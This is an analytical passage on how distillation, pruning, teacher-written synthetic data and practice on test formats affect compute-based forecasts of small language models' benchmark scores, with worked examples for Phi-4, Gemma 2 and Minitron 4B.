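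Writing the synthetic text is probably the smaller part of the missing compute. Abdin and colleagues generated about 400 billion tokens of it. A hypothetical teacher with 200 billion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs to write them, a fifth of what Phi-4 used in training. If the teacher wrote ten tokens for every one the researchers kept, it would need about twice Phi-4's training compute. Adding the first amount would cut Phi-4's lead over Meta's trend line from about 14-fold to 12-fold, and adding the second instead would cut it to about 5-fold.

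The missing compute would have to be about 13 times Phi-4's own, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, to remove the lead completely. Abdin and colleagues describe GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, but a leading model of 2024 probably used more than 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

So the missing compute is large enough to explain the lead, but that doesn't show that it does. In DatologyAI's experiments, plain summaries by an 8-billion-parameter model raised scores, so some of the benefit of synthetic text doesn't depend on a strong teacher. The most direct test would be to repeat the Phi recipe with a much weaker model writing the text, but Microsoft has not published such a test.

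### Matching a teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training uses only the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. Distillation on probabilities compares the student's whole list with the teacher's. At one position in the text, the loss is

L_KD = − Σ p_T(a) × ln p_S(a)

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token a, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

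Suppose a training sentence reads "She poured the tea into a mug". The table shows the probabilities that two student models assign to four candidates for the last word.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| pot | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| car | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Ordinary loss** | | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| **Distillation loss** | | 1.01 | 2.37 |

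Both students gave "mug" a probability of 0.30, so their ordinary loss is the same. Student B's distillation loss is far higher because it gave too much probability to "car". Ordinary training would eventually correct this mistake after enough sentences about tea, but training on the teacher's probabilities corrects it in one sentence.

Developers can also mix the two losses:

L = (1 − λ) × L_ordinary + λ × L_KD

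When λ is 0, this is ordinary training, and when λ is 1, the student learns only from the teacher. The full list of probabilities is large because it covers a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so Google trains the student on a sample of 256 tokens at each position, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

The clearest evidence from Google is an experiment in *Gemma 2* (Google DeepMind, 2024). The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3% without the teacher and 67.7% with it. If scores on those benchmarks rise with compute at about the same rate as scores on MMLU-Pro, the teacher helped as much as multiplying training compute by about 2.6. The gain was similar in a second experiment, where a 400-million-parameter model trained with a teacher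 predicted held-out text as well as a 1-billion-parameter model trained without one.

Running the teacher uses up most of this saving. The teacher has to process every token that the student trains on, at two operations per parameter. The student uses six, so the extra compute relative to the student's own is

2N_T / 6N_S = N_T / 3N_S

where N_T and N_S are the parameters of the teacher and student. In the 2-billion-parameter experiment, the teacher adds 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs to the student's 6 × 10²¹. The total is 2.2 times what the student used by itself, for a gain of about 2.6, and this leaves out the compute that went into training the teacher.

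Counting the teacher's compute also changes how the finished Gemma 2 9B compares with Llama 3 8B. Gemma scored 71.3% on MMLU, against 66.6% for Llama, with 60% of the training compute before counting the teacher. *Gemma 2* implies that the 9B model's teacher had 27 billion parameters. If so, running the teacher doubled Gemma's compute, to about 20% more than Llama's.

### Pruning a larger model

A pruned model starts with parameters that have already been trained. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe how Nvidia made the Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B. They ran 1,024 samples of text through the large model and measured how strongly each of its internal parts responded. They removed the parts that responded least, leaving about 8 billion parameters, and trained the smaller model to match the original's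 output probabilities. They then pruned the 8-billion-parameter model to make Minitron 4B.

The head start from pruning is large. After retraining on only 1.8 billion tokens, a pruned 8-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.05. A model of about the same size that started from random parameters had a loss of 3.95 after the same training.

Muralidharan and colleagues also compared ways of making a 4-billion-parameter model. The runs in this table used equal compute, counting the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it.

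| Method | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, ordinary training | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Pruned from 15B, ordinary training | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15B, distillation | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B, distillation | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

Pruning alone raised the HellaSwag score but left the MMLU score at chance. MMLU improved only when the pruned model was also trained on the teacher's probabilities. That improvement can't be converted to a compute factor because the ordinary model scores no better than chance.

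A pruned model keeps some of its parent's abilities better than others. Minitron 4B scored 58.6% on MMLU, fairly close to its parent's 66.6%, but only 24.1% on GSM8K, about half of its parent's 48.5%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar loss in a model that Nvidia made by removing half the layers of a Llama model. After about 94 billion tokens of distillation, the pruned model kept 49% of its parent's accuracy on GSM8K and 34% on a coding test. Forecasts for pruned models should therefore be lower for mathematics and code than for multiple-choice knowledge tests, at least when the retraining is short.

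Longer retraining seems to help. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral pruned from a 24-billion-parameter parent and retrained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. The 14-billion-parameter base model scored 67.6% on MATH, above its parent's 55.8%, and 74.9% on TriviaQA, below the parent's 79.3%. It also roughly matched Qwen3 14B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. The 6ND estimate puts the compute for Mistral's model at no more than a twelfth of that for Qwen3 14B, but it leaves out the compute used for the parent.

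### Minitron 4B with its parent included

Minitron 4B is a good test case because Nvidia has published the size and training length of both parent and student. The model has 4.19 billion parameters, and Nvidia retrained it on 94 billion tokens:

6 × (4.19 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs

Mertens and colleagues put Minitron 4B's training compute at 10^21.4 FLOP. Their regression predicts a score of 2.8% (log-odds of −3.54) for a small developer's model with this much compute. Minitron 4B scored 18.0% (log-odds of −1.52). The residual is 2.03, which corresponds to a compute factor of about 370.

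*Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) says that the parent model trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training its 15.6 billion parameters on that much data took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Retraining the intermediate 8-billion-parameter model and running the teacher for both students adds about 1 × 10²² FLOPs. The total is about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 320 times the figure in the regression.

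With the larger total, the predicted score is 17.3% and the residual is 0.05, so almost the whole gap disappears. Meta's trend line is higher, and Minitron 4B would fall about 0.5 log-odds below it. That shortfall is to be expected, because most of the compute went into a model that was better than Minitron 4B.

The calculation also casts doubt on Nvidia's developer effect, which accounts for 1.41 of Minitron's original residual. If several of Nvidia's models in the sample are pruned, much of the company's apparent 61-fold advantage over small developers could come from not counting the compute used to train the larger models they were pruned from.

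Many other developers also train on text from stronger models, and the trend line leaves out that compute too. Adding the teacher's compute for only one model makes it look worse against competitors whose teachers remain uncounted. A fair comparison would correct every model in the sample, but the published information isn't enough to do that.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues asked when a developer should distil at all. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss. With some symbols changed, it is

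L_S = L_T + h × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

h = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L_alone))^(1/f))^(−kf)

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S and D_S are the student's numbers of parameters and training tokens, and L_alone is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. The remaining letters are constants to fit. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used in the fit.

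The first part of the formula is the loss of a student that copies its teacher perfectly. The second part is the extra loss from copying imperfectly, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The teacher's size and training length affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss.

A better teacher lowers L_T but raises h, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, h rises more than L_T falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

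Busbridge and colleagues used the formula to compare distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. The total compute is approximately

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where D_T is the number of tokens used to train the teacher. The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher and the third for training the teacher.

If a developer already has a teacher, so that the third term is zero, distillation works better than ordinary training at modest compute budgets. Ordinary training catches up once the budget is large enough, and the larger the student, the more compute this takes. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training works better at every budget. The researchers note that the opposite result would be strange, since it would mean that learning through another model beat learning directly from the data.

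This limits how much distillation can explain. Small models now train on so many tokens that ordinary training may already match distillation, at least in loss. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, which is about 890 per parameter and 16 times as many as any run in the study used.

Test scores may not follow the loss so closely, though. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had been trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. The table shows how much some of these teachers improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with ordinary training.

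| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +2.8% |

Even a teacher that was smaller than the student and had trained for less time helped a little. The strongest teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, helped less than the same model did after 30 billion tokens. In several cases the student did better on benchmarks without getting better at predicting text like its training data. A forecast that predicts loss from compute, and then scores from loss, would miss this gain.

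But the gains are small. They are relative, so a 4.3% gain raises the student's average from 40.1% to about 41.8%. An ordinary model of the same size reached 41.9% after 80 billion tokens, and scored the same after 100 billion. The best teachers therefore helped about as much as 1.6 to 2 times the training compute would have. Running the 8-billion-parameter teacher multiplies the compute by 2.6, so distillation from it would be less efficient than ordinary training, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

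*Ministral 3* reports the same capacity gap at a larger scale. Mistral got better pretraining results when the teacher was the students' 24-billion-parameter parent model than when it was the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. A more capable teacher therefore does not necessarily make a student beat its compute-based prediction by more.

Lu and Liu usually got the best results by mixing the two losses, but Mistral got better results by training only on the teacher's probabilities, which Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia also preferred. Mistral and Nvidia were both training pruned copies of the teacher, which may imitate it more easily than a student that starts from random parameters.

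In these experiments, training a student to match a teacher's probabilities helps about as much as multiplying its training compute by 1.6 to 2.6. That gain is useful, but it is far smaller than Minitron's factor of 370, most of which comes from starting with a trained model, and well below Phi-4's 14-fold lead over Meta's line. The comparison with Phi-4 is indirect, because a student can learn different things from a teacher's text than from its probabilities.

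### How to charge for the teacher

The size of a distilled model's residual depends on how much of the teacher's compute the forecaster counts. For Minitron 4B, the possible answers range over two orders of magnitude:

| What the forecaster counts | Compute (FLOPs) | Residual | Compute factor over small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.03 | 370 |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 1.75 | 170 |
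| The above and a third of the parent's training | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| Everything, including the 8B model in between | 7.6 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 1.2 |

Counting only the student's training compute works well for forecasting how an established developer's next small model will score. Google and Nvidia already have teacher models and will use them again. Their past models had teachers too, so a developer effect fitted to those models already includes the benefit. Adding the teacher's compute to the new model alone would count that benefit twice.

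Anyone estimating what a newcomer could achieve without access to a stronger model, or how much more the field now gets from a unit of compute, should count all the compute used to train both the student and its teacher. Minitron 4B used a fiftieth of the compute of the first model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, but this was possible only because its parent had already been trained with 300 times as much compute as Minitron 4B.

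Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students makes sense when the question is how much compute a whole range of models takes. Muralidharan and colleagues report that each Minitron model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch. But for the family of three, including the 15-billion-parameter parent, they estimate that total compute fell only 1.8-fold. Training the parent takes almost all of the remaining compute.

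When a teacher's training compute is shared among its uses, it is hard to decide how large each share should be. A third is reasonable for Minitron, because the parent model produced two students and is also useful itself. Phi-4's teacher was GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained to serve millions of people, so Microsoft's share of that compute would be tiny by any sensible rule. Counting all of GPT-4o's compute would probably eliminate Phi-4's lead, while counting only Microsoft's share would barely reduce it.

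Counting training compute takes particular care when a model is the last in a long chain. In an example from *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a developer pruned a large model three times in a row. The developer retrained the first student, which used 19 billion parameters per token, on 1 trillion tokens. It retrained the next two, which used 10 billion and 4.5 billion, on 200 billion tokens each. Retraining the last student took about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but retraining all three took 24 times as much, not counting the original model's training.

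Often, a forecaster won't have the figures for any of this. For Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, even the student's own compute is unknown.

### Phi-4 against its teacher

The main argument against the teacher explanation is that Phi-4 beats its teacher on some tests. A student that only copied GPT-4o should do no better than GPT-4o. These are some of the scores that Abdin and colleagues report, in per cent:

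| Benchmark | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Abdin and colleagues take Phi-4's leads over GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so some of the lead there could be luck, but the lead on MATH supports the same conclusion. However, the argument covers only part of Phi-4's performance, because GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11 of the 13 benchmarks in their comparison.

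Phi-4 could also have beaten GPT-4o on these two tests by learning from its teacher's best answers. For questions that lacked reliable solutions, Abdin and colleagues generated several answers and kept the most common one. Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If it makes nine independent attempts, more than half will be correct 73% of the time. A student trained on the most common answers could then get more questions right in one attempt than the teacher does.

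Voting works only when the teacher gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting makes the training data worse.

Checking answers by some other means is more effective. Abdin and colleagues ran tests on synthetic code, and such tests can identify a working program even when most attempts fail. A teacher that solves a problem in one attempt out of five has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in nine attempts. The student then learns only from the answer that passes the test.

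This method still depends on the teacher, because it can only select from what the teacher can produce. It also takes more compute, since the teacher writes many answers for each one the student sees. But the tests add information that the teacher's own judgement doesn't supply, and so do the questions and source passages that people wrote. GPT-4o and the selection therefore both contributed to Phi-4's MATH score, and comparing final scores can't show how much each contributed.

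The low SimpleQA score fits this account. Selection is most useful where a model can work out an answer and someone can check it, as in mathematics, but it can't give a 14-billion-parameter model the capacity to store as many obscure facts as a much larger one. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, beating its parent on MATH but trailing it on TriviaQA.

The choice of teacher may also matter for Mistral's model. In a test with its 3-billion-parameter model, Mistral found that a post-trained teacher gave much better results in mathematics and code than the same teacher's base version, with almost no difference on knowledge tests. A student can thus gain some of the benefits of its teacher's post-training during its own pretraining.

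A small model can also inherit unwanted traits from its teacher, and some of what the Minitron models inherited from Nemotron-4 15B may be familiarity with tests. Parmar and colleagues gave Nemotron-4 15B a small number of benchmark-style questions near the end of its training, and Nvidia used the same late-stage data to retrain the Minitron models.

### Phi-4-reasoning and borrowed reasoning

The teacher's influence is more obvious in Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft released in 2025. Microsoft made it by fine-tuning Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts, with long worked answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. In these answers, o3-mini tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails. Phi-4 learned to write in the same way before giving its final answer.

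Like other post-training, this fine-tuning barely changes the 6ND estimate, so a forecast based on training compute would give Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning nearly the same score. The estimate leaves out the compute OpenAI used to train o3-mini to reason and the compute Phi-4-reasoning uses to write its longer answers.

A stronger teacher seems to be more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Mistral's models learned less from Mistral Medium than from their own parent model during pretraining, but they benefited from the stronger model in post-training. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers, Mistral's smallest reasoning model, with 3 billion parameters, produced rambling output that sometimes never ended. Training it to match the probabilities of a larger reasoning model reduced the problem.

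Forecasters don't yet have a well-tested formula for these gains. The law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted covers only pretraining loss. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for a similar law for post-training that would predict the amount and speed of transfer from the sizes of the teacher and student. Until such a law has accurately predicted results for new models, the safest approach is to forecast reasoning models separately and compare each one with others that had a similar teacher.

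## The case that practice on the test format explains it

Training on a teacher model's worked answers also exposes a student model to the format of test questions. A model trained on millions of questions with answers learns to respond to four lettered options with a single letter, while one trained mostly on web pages may choose a letter almost at random even if it has learned the relevant fact. Some of a small model's lead could therefore come from practice on benchmark-style tasks.

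Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a benchmark's task in training, without using the benchmark's own questions. They don't regard it as cheating. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data (requests paired with answers) into their pretraining text, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's text to resemble question answering. Google and Meta compared benchmark scores when choosing the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3, which can favour test-like text even if nobody intends it.

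### Newer and older models at equal compute

Developers' reports began to mention these practices in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore split 56 base models at November 2023 and measured how much better the newer ones did for their training compute. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and all of them took MMLU and GSM8K under the same setup. The regression, with one symbol simplified, was

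A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + error

A is accuracy, C is training compute from the 6ND formula, and r is the score from random guessing. Scores stay at r until log C reaches c and then rise with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

The newer models' lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Llama 2 70B, which used ten times the training compute of Llama 2 7B, scored 26 points higher on MMLU and, in Microsoft's tests, 48 points higher on GSM8K. At those rates, matching the newer models' leads would take about 1.9 times the compute on MMLU and about 2.5 times on GSM8K.

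The researchers then gave every model the same practice. For multiple choice, they used an extra training set that comes with MMLU, which has about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests (30 million tokens). For mathematics, they used about 600,000 problems with solutions from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math (200 million tokens). Each model trained on both sets three times. For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, the mathematics practice takes about 0.03% as much compute as pretraining.

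After this fine-tuning, the newer and older models differed by about half a point on each benchmark, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, in some cases from chance to well above it. One would expect this if the newer models had already had similar practice.

The result holds with other cutoff dates and learning rates. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 left a gap of at most 1.4 points after fine-tuning. When the researchers gave the newer models the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' original settings, the MMLU gap was still only half a point.

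All of the progress that Mertens and colleagues estimate was shared across the field came at almost the same dividing line. Some of what looks like a general improvement in training may therefore be practice on the test format.

A nonsignificant result rules out less on GSM8K than on MMLU, because the GSM8K estimate is less precise. In a second analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the lead that practice doesn't account for at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and zero on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A real lead of 6 points on GSM8K would be compatible with that estimate.

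### Recreating the gap with older models

If practice caused the gap, giving older models the same practice should recreate the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger pre-November models for one pass over the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over older ones. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals further, the differences fell to 0.6 points.

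A classifier trained to tell newer models from older ones by their compute and GSM8K score was right 74% of the time for models as released. After the older models had practised on 64,000 examples, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

The experiment shows that practice on the test format is enough to produce a gap of this size and shape. It can't show that practice caused the observed gap, because most developers don't publish their pretraining text, and better mathematical training could raise the same scores.

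### Multiple choice or completion

Changing the test format gives more direct evidence because it needs no extra training. In the completion, or "cloze", format, the tester shows the model a question without any options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer as the next piece of text. In the multiple-choice format, the tester lists the options and the model picks a letter. Both formats use the same questions and require the same knowledge.

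HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge normally use completion, while MMLU normally uses multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on all three benchmarks in both formats. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Completion | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
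| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Only the differences in the multiple-choice column are significant. The newer models were better at choosing the letter of the right answer but showed no clear sign of knowing more. Leaked questions probably don't explain their lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, since it appeared only after the researchers put the questions into an unusual format.

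Practice also lowers the training compute at which scores begin to rise. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed at chance until about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Fine-tuning these models on 64,000 examples brought that threshold down to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than a twentieth as much. A curve fitted to models without this practice will predict a score near chance for a small model, so a small model that has had the practice can easily beat the prediction.

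### Family efficiency and data quality

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task is "possibly the primary" way for a model family to become more efficient, which could help explain the differences in efficiency that Ruan and colleagues found between families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 models with similar compute, and the Pythia models, whose training data contained little test-like text, scored no better than chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend. This comparison covers only three families, but fine-tuning also changed the rankings across all 56 models. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places, and one moved 21.

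They also conclude that "higher quality" training text may simply contain more material that resembles tests. They point to DataComp-LM, whose best filter learned from instructions paired with answers. However, they did not check whether equal fine-tuning removes the differences between models trained on differently filtered text.

Deliberately choosing pretraining text that resembles a benchmark improves benchmark scores. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. It then uses a classifier to find similar documents in a much larger collection and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text. DataComp-LM's filter could easily be selecting some test-like text by accident.

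Practice on the test format probably explains only part of the benefit of better data. In DatologyAI's experiments, conversational text helped only modestly, while plain summaries helped even though they contained no questions or answers. Practice on the format also overlaps with learning the subject. A page that poses a chemistry question and explains the answer teaches some chemistry and gives practice at answering questions.

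### Chat models and newer benchmarks

Phi-4's published scores are for a post-trained model, so the results for such models matter as much as those for base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, but giving all the models the same fine-tuning cut those leads to 0.1 and 2.7. Post-training alone had therefore not given the models equal practice on the test format. The researchers think this is because the developers of early chat models, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, aimed to please users rather than to score well on benchmarks.

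Newer benchmarks are a harder test for the explanation. The researchers ran the base models they had already fine-tuned on five benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, without adapting the fine-tuning data to these tests. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
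| MMLU-Pro, cut to four options | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The lead vanished on GPQA and MuSR, but it shrank by only a third on MMLU-Pro and a fifth on MATH Level 5, and remained significant on both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice didn't match these tests closely enough. Most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice at answering with letters beyond D. On the four-option version of MMLU-Pro, the remaining lead was no longer significant, which supports their explanation.

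The mathematics result is less settled. They point out that MATH Level 5 uses much more typeset notation than their training problems, but they didn't run a matching experiment. Newer models may also be better at hard mathematics.

### How far this reaches Phi

The study included no Phi models among its 56 base models and 36 chat models, so it can't show whether Phi would keep its lead if all the models were fine-tuned equally.

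Microsoft's training methods fit the definition, since Phi-1.5's textbooks contained exercises with answers and Phi-4's developers used benchmark results to choose its data mixture.

The change in the training compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise gives a rough idea of how much of Phi-1.5's advantage practice could explain. In Ruan and colleagues' data, Phi-1.5 scored about 44% with roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The estimate assumes that scores rise in a straight line, on a logarithmic scale of compute, from 25% at the starting point to Llama 2 70B's 70%. On that assumption, an ordinary model would need about 63 times Phi-1.5's compute to reach 44% using the starting point for unpractised models, and about 10 times using the starting point after 64,000 practice examples.

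On this estimate, practice accounts for a little over two-fifths of Phi-1.5's lead on a logarithmic scale. Using the 38% score that Microsoft's researchers reported, the factor falls from 36 to about 4, and practice accounts for about three-fifths. Both shares assume that Phi-1.5 had already received as much useful practice as the fine-tuned models.

Other results for Phi-1.5 suggest that skill with lettered options doesn't fully explain its scores. The version trained on synthetic text beat the web-only version by 11.5 points on ARC-Challenge. If the researchers used that benchmark's usual completion format, the models weren't choosing letters, so the first version must have learned some science from the synthetic text, or at least how to answer science questions.

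Phi-2 beats Llama 2 7B by about 45 points on GSM8K. Practice raised the older models' scores on that benchmark by an average of 22 points, about half of that lead. The gain may have varied widely between models, so practice could explain considerably more or less of Phi-2's lead.

Practice on the test format is a weaker explanation for Phi-4's lead on MMLU-Pro. Equal fine-tuning removed 1.2 points of the newer models' advantage on that benchmark. Near a score of 20%, about the middle of the range for these base models, 1.2 points correspond to a compute factor of about 1.5 on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated. Phi-4's lead over Meta's trend line corresponds to a compute factor of about 14. Phi-4 may have had far more practice than the average newer model, and fine-tuning on questions with ten options would probably have removed more of the gap. But some of the Meta models used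 to fit the trend line are also recent and had some practice too.

### Train-before-test

Later work turned the adjustment into a general way of comparing models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and then tested them. The models came from six families and had up to 14 billion parameters, and again none was a Phi model.

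The researchers tested whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

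Zhang and colleagues also ran the same kind of principal component analysis as Ruan and colleagues. The first component captured 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after it, and models with more training compute scored higher on it. Some of the seemingly separate capabilities that distinguish model families may therefore reflect different amounts of practice. These results may look slightly stronger than they should because the researchers left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning produced anomalies, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

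They interpret a model's score after fine-tuning as its "potential" and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score. A public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, now ranks models by their scores after fine-tuning. The ordinary score is still the relevant one for someone who plans to use a model as released.

Such a leaderboard could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which developers decide how much effort to spend on raising their scores. Under ordinary testing, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. If the tester fine-tunes every model first, the game has a single equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by underlying quality. But this is a mathematical result about a simplified game, and it assumes that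 each model has a single underlying quality.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, support the basic idea but criticise how it has been carried out. The extra training set for MMLU consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, while MMLU itself tests knowledge. For some benchmarks, no suitable training set exists. The choice of data can also change the result. When they fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

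Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a reward. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. This second stage never uses the correct answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions in MATH500 and found that they did almost equally well on the other half.

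Researchers have fine-tuned several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, to reason better. In published results, these versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. When all the models got equal practice under this method, the lead almost disappeared. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on MATH500. With practice, the base model went from 0.6% to 40.5%, while a fine-tuned version went from 50.0% to 46.3%.

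The scores before practice came from the original papers and the scores after practice came from Wang and Heckel's own tests, so differences in setup may account for some of the change. But a base model whose score rises from almost zero to 40% after being shown at most one correct answer clearly had some mathematical ability that the original test didn't measure.

### Does equal fine-tuning erase real differences?

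Giving all models the same fine-tuning could hide a real advantage by teaching the weaker models what the stronger ones had already learned. Suppose one model learned mathematics well in pretraining and another learned it badly. They may get similar scores after both are fine-tuned on 600,000 worked problems, but that wouldn't mean they were equally good at mathematics before.

This is a serious problem for the GSM8K result. The mathematics data contained about as many tokens as the exercises that raised phi-1's HumanEval score by more than 20 points. OpenAI's models wrote much of it, so the fine-tuning also trained every model partly on text from a stronger model. If Phi's advantage comes from training on problems and solutions written by a stronger model, fine-tuning its competitors on the same kind of text would remove that advantage.

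Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that benchmark scores after fine-tuning reflect differences that the models acquired in pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each base model predicted new text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers. The models' rankings on this measure agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78.

That answers the worry that the adjusted rankings are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning preserves every useful difference. A model could be unusually good at mathematics without being better at predicting Wikipedia articles. This is especially likely for Phi models, because so much of their training text is unlike ordinary web pages.

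Some differences remain after equal practice. In Wang and Heckel's experiments, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much larger reasoning model, R1, kept a consistent lead. They did so even though the tests limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, which probably held back models that reason at length. Learning from a strong teacher model can therefore give a model an advantage that practice on the test doesn't reproduce, at least when the practice includes no teacher.

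A very small change to a model can also improve its scores. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests "shift adapters", small additions to a trained network, on 18 models and 17 tasks. The adapters raised accuracy by an average of 12.4 points on the tasks they were trained on. Adapters this small can store little new knowledge, so most of the gain probably came from better use of knowledge already in the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed all of their models' parameters, which leaves much more room for learning.

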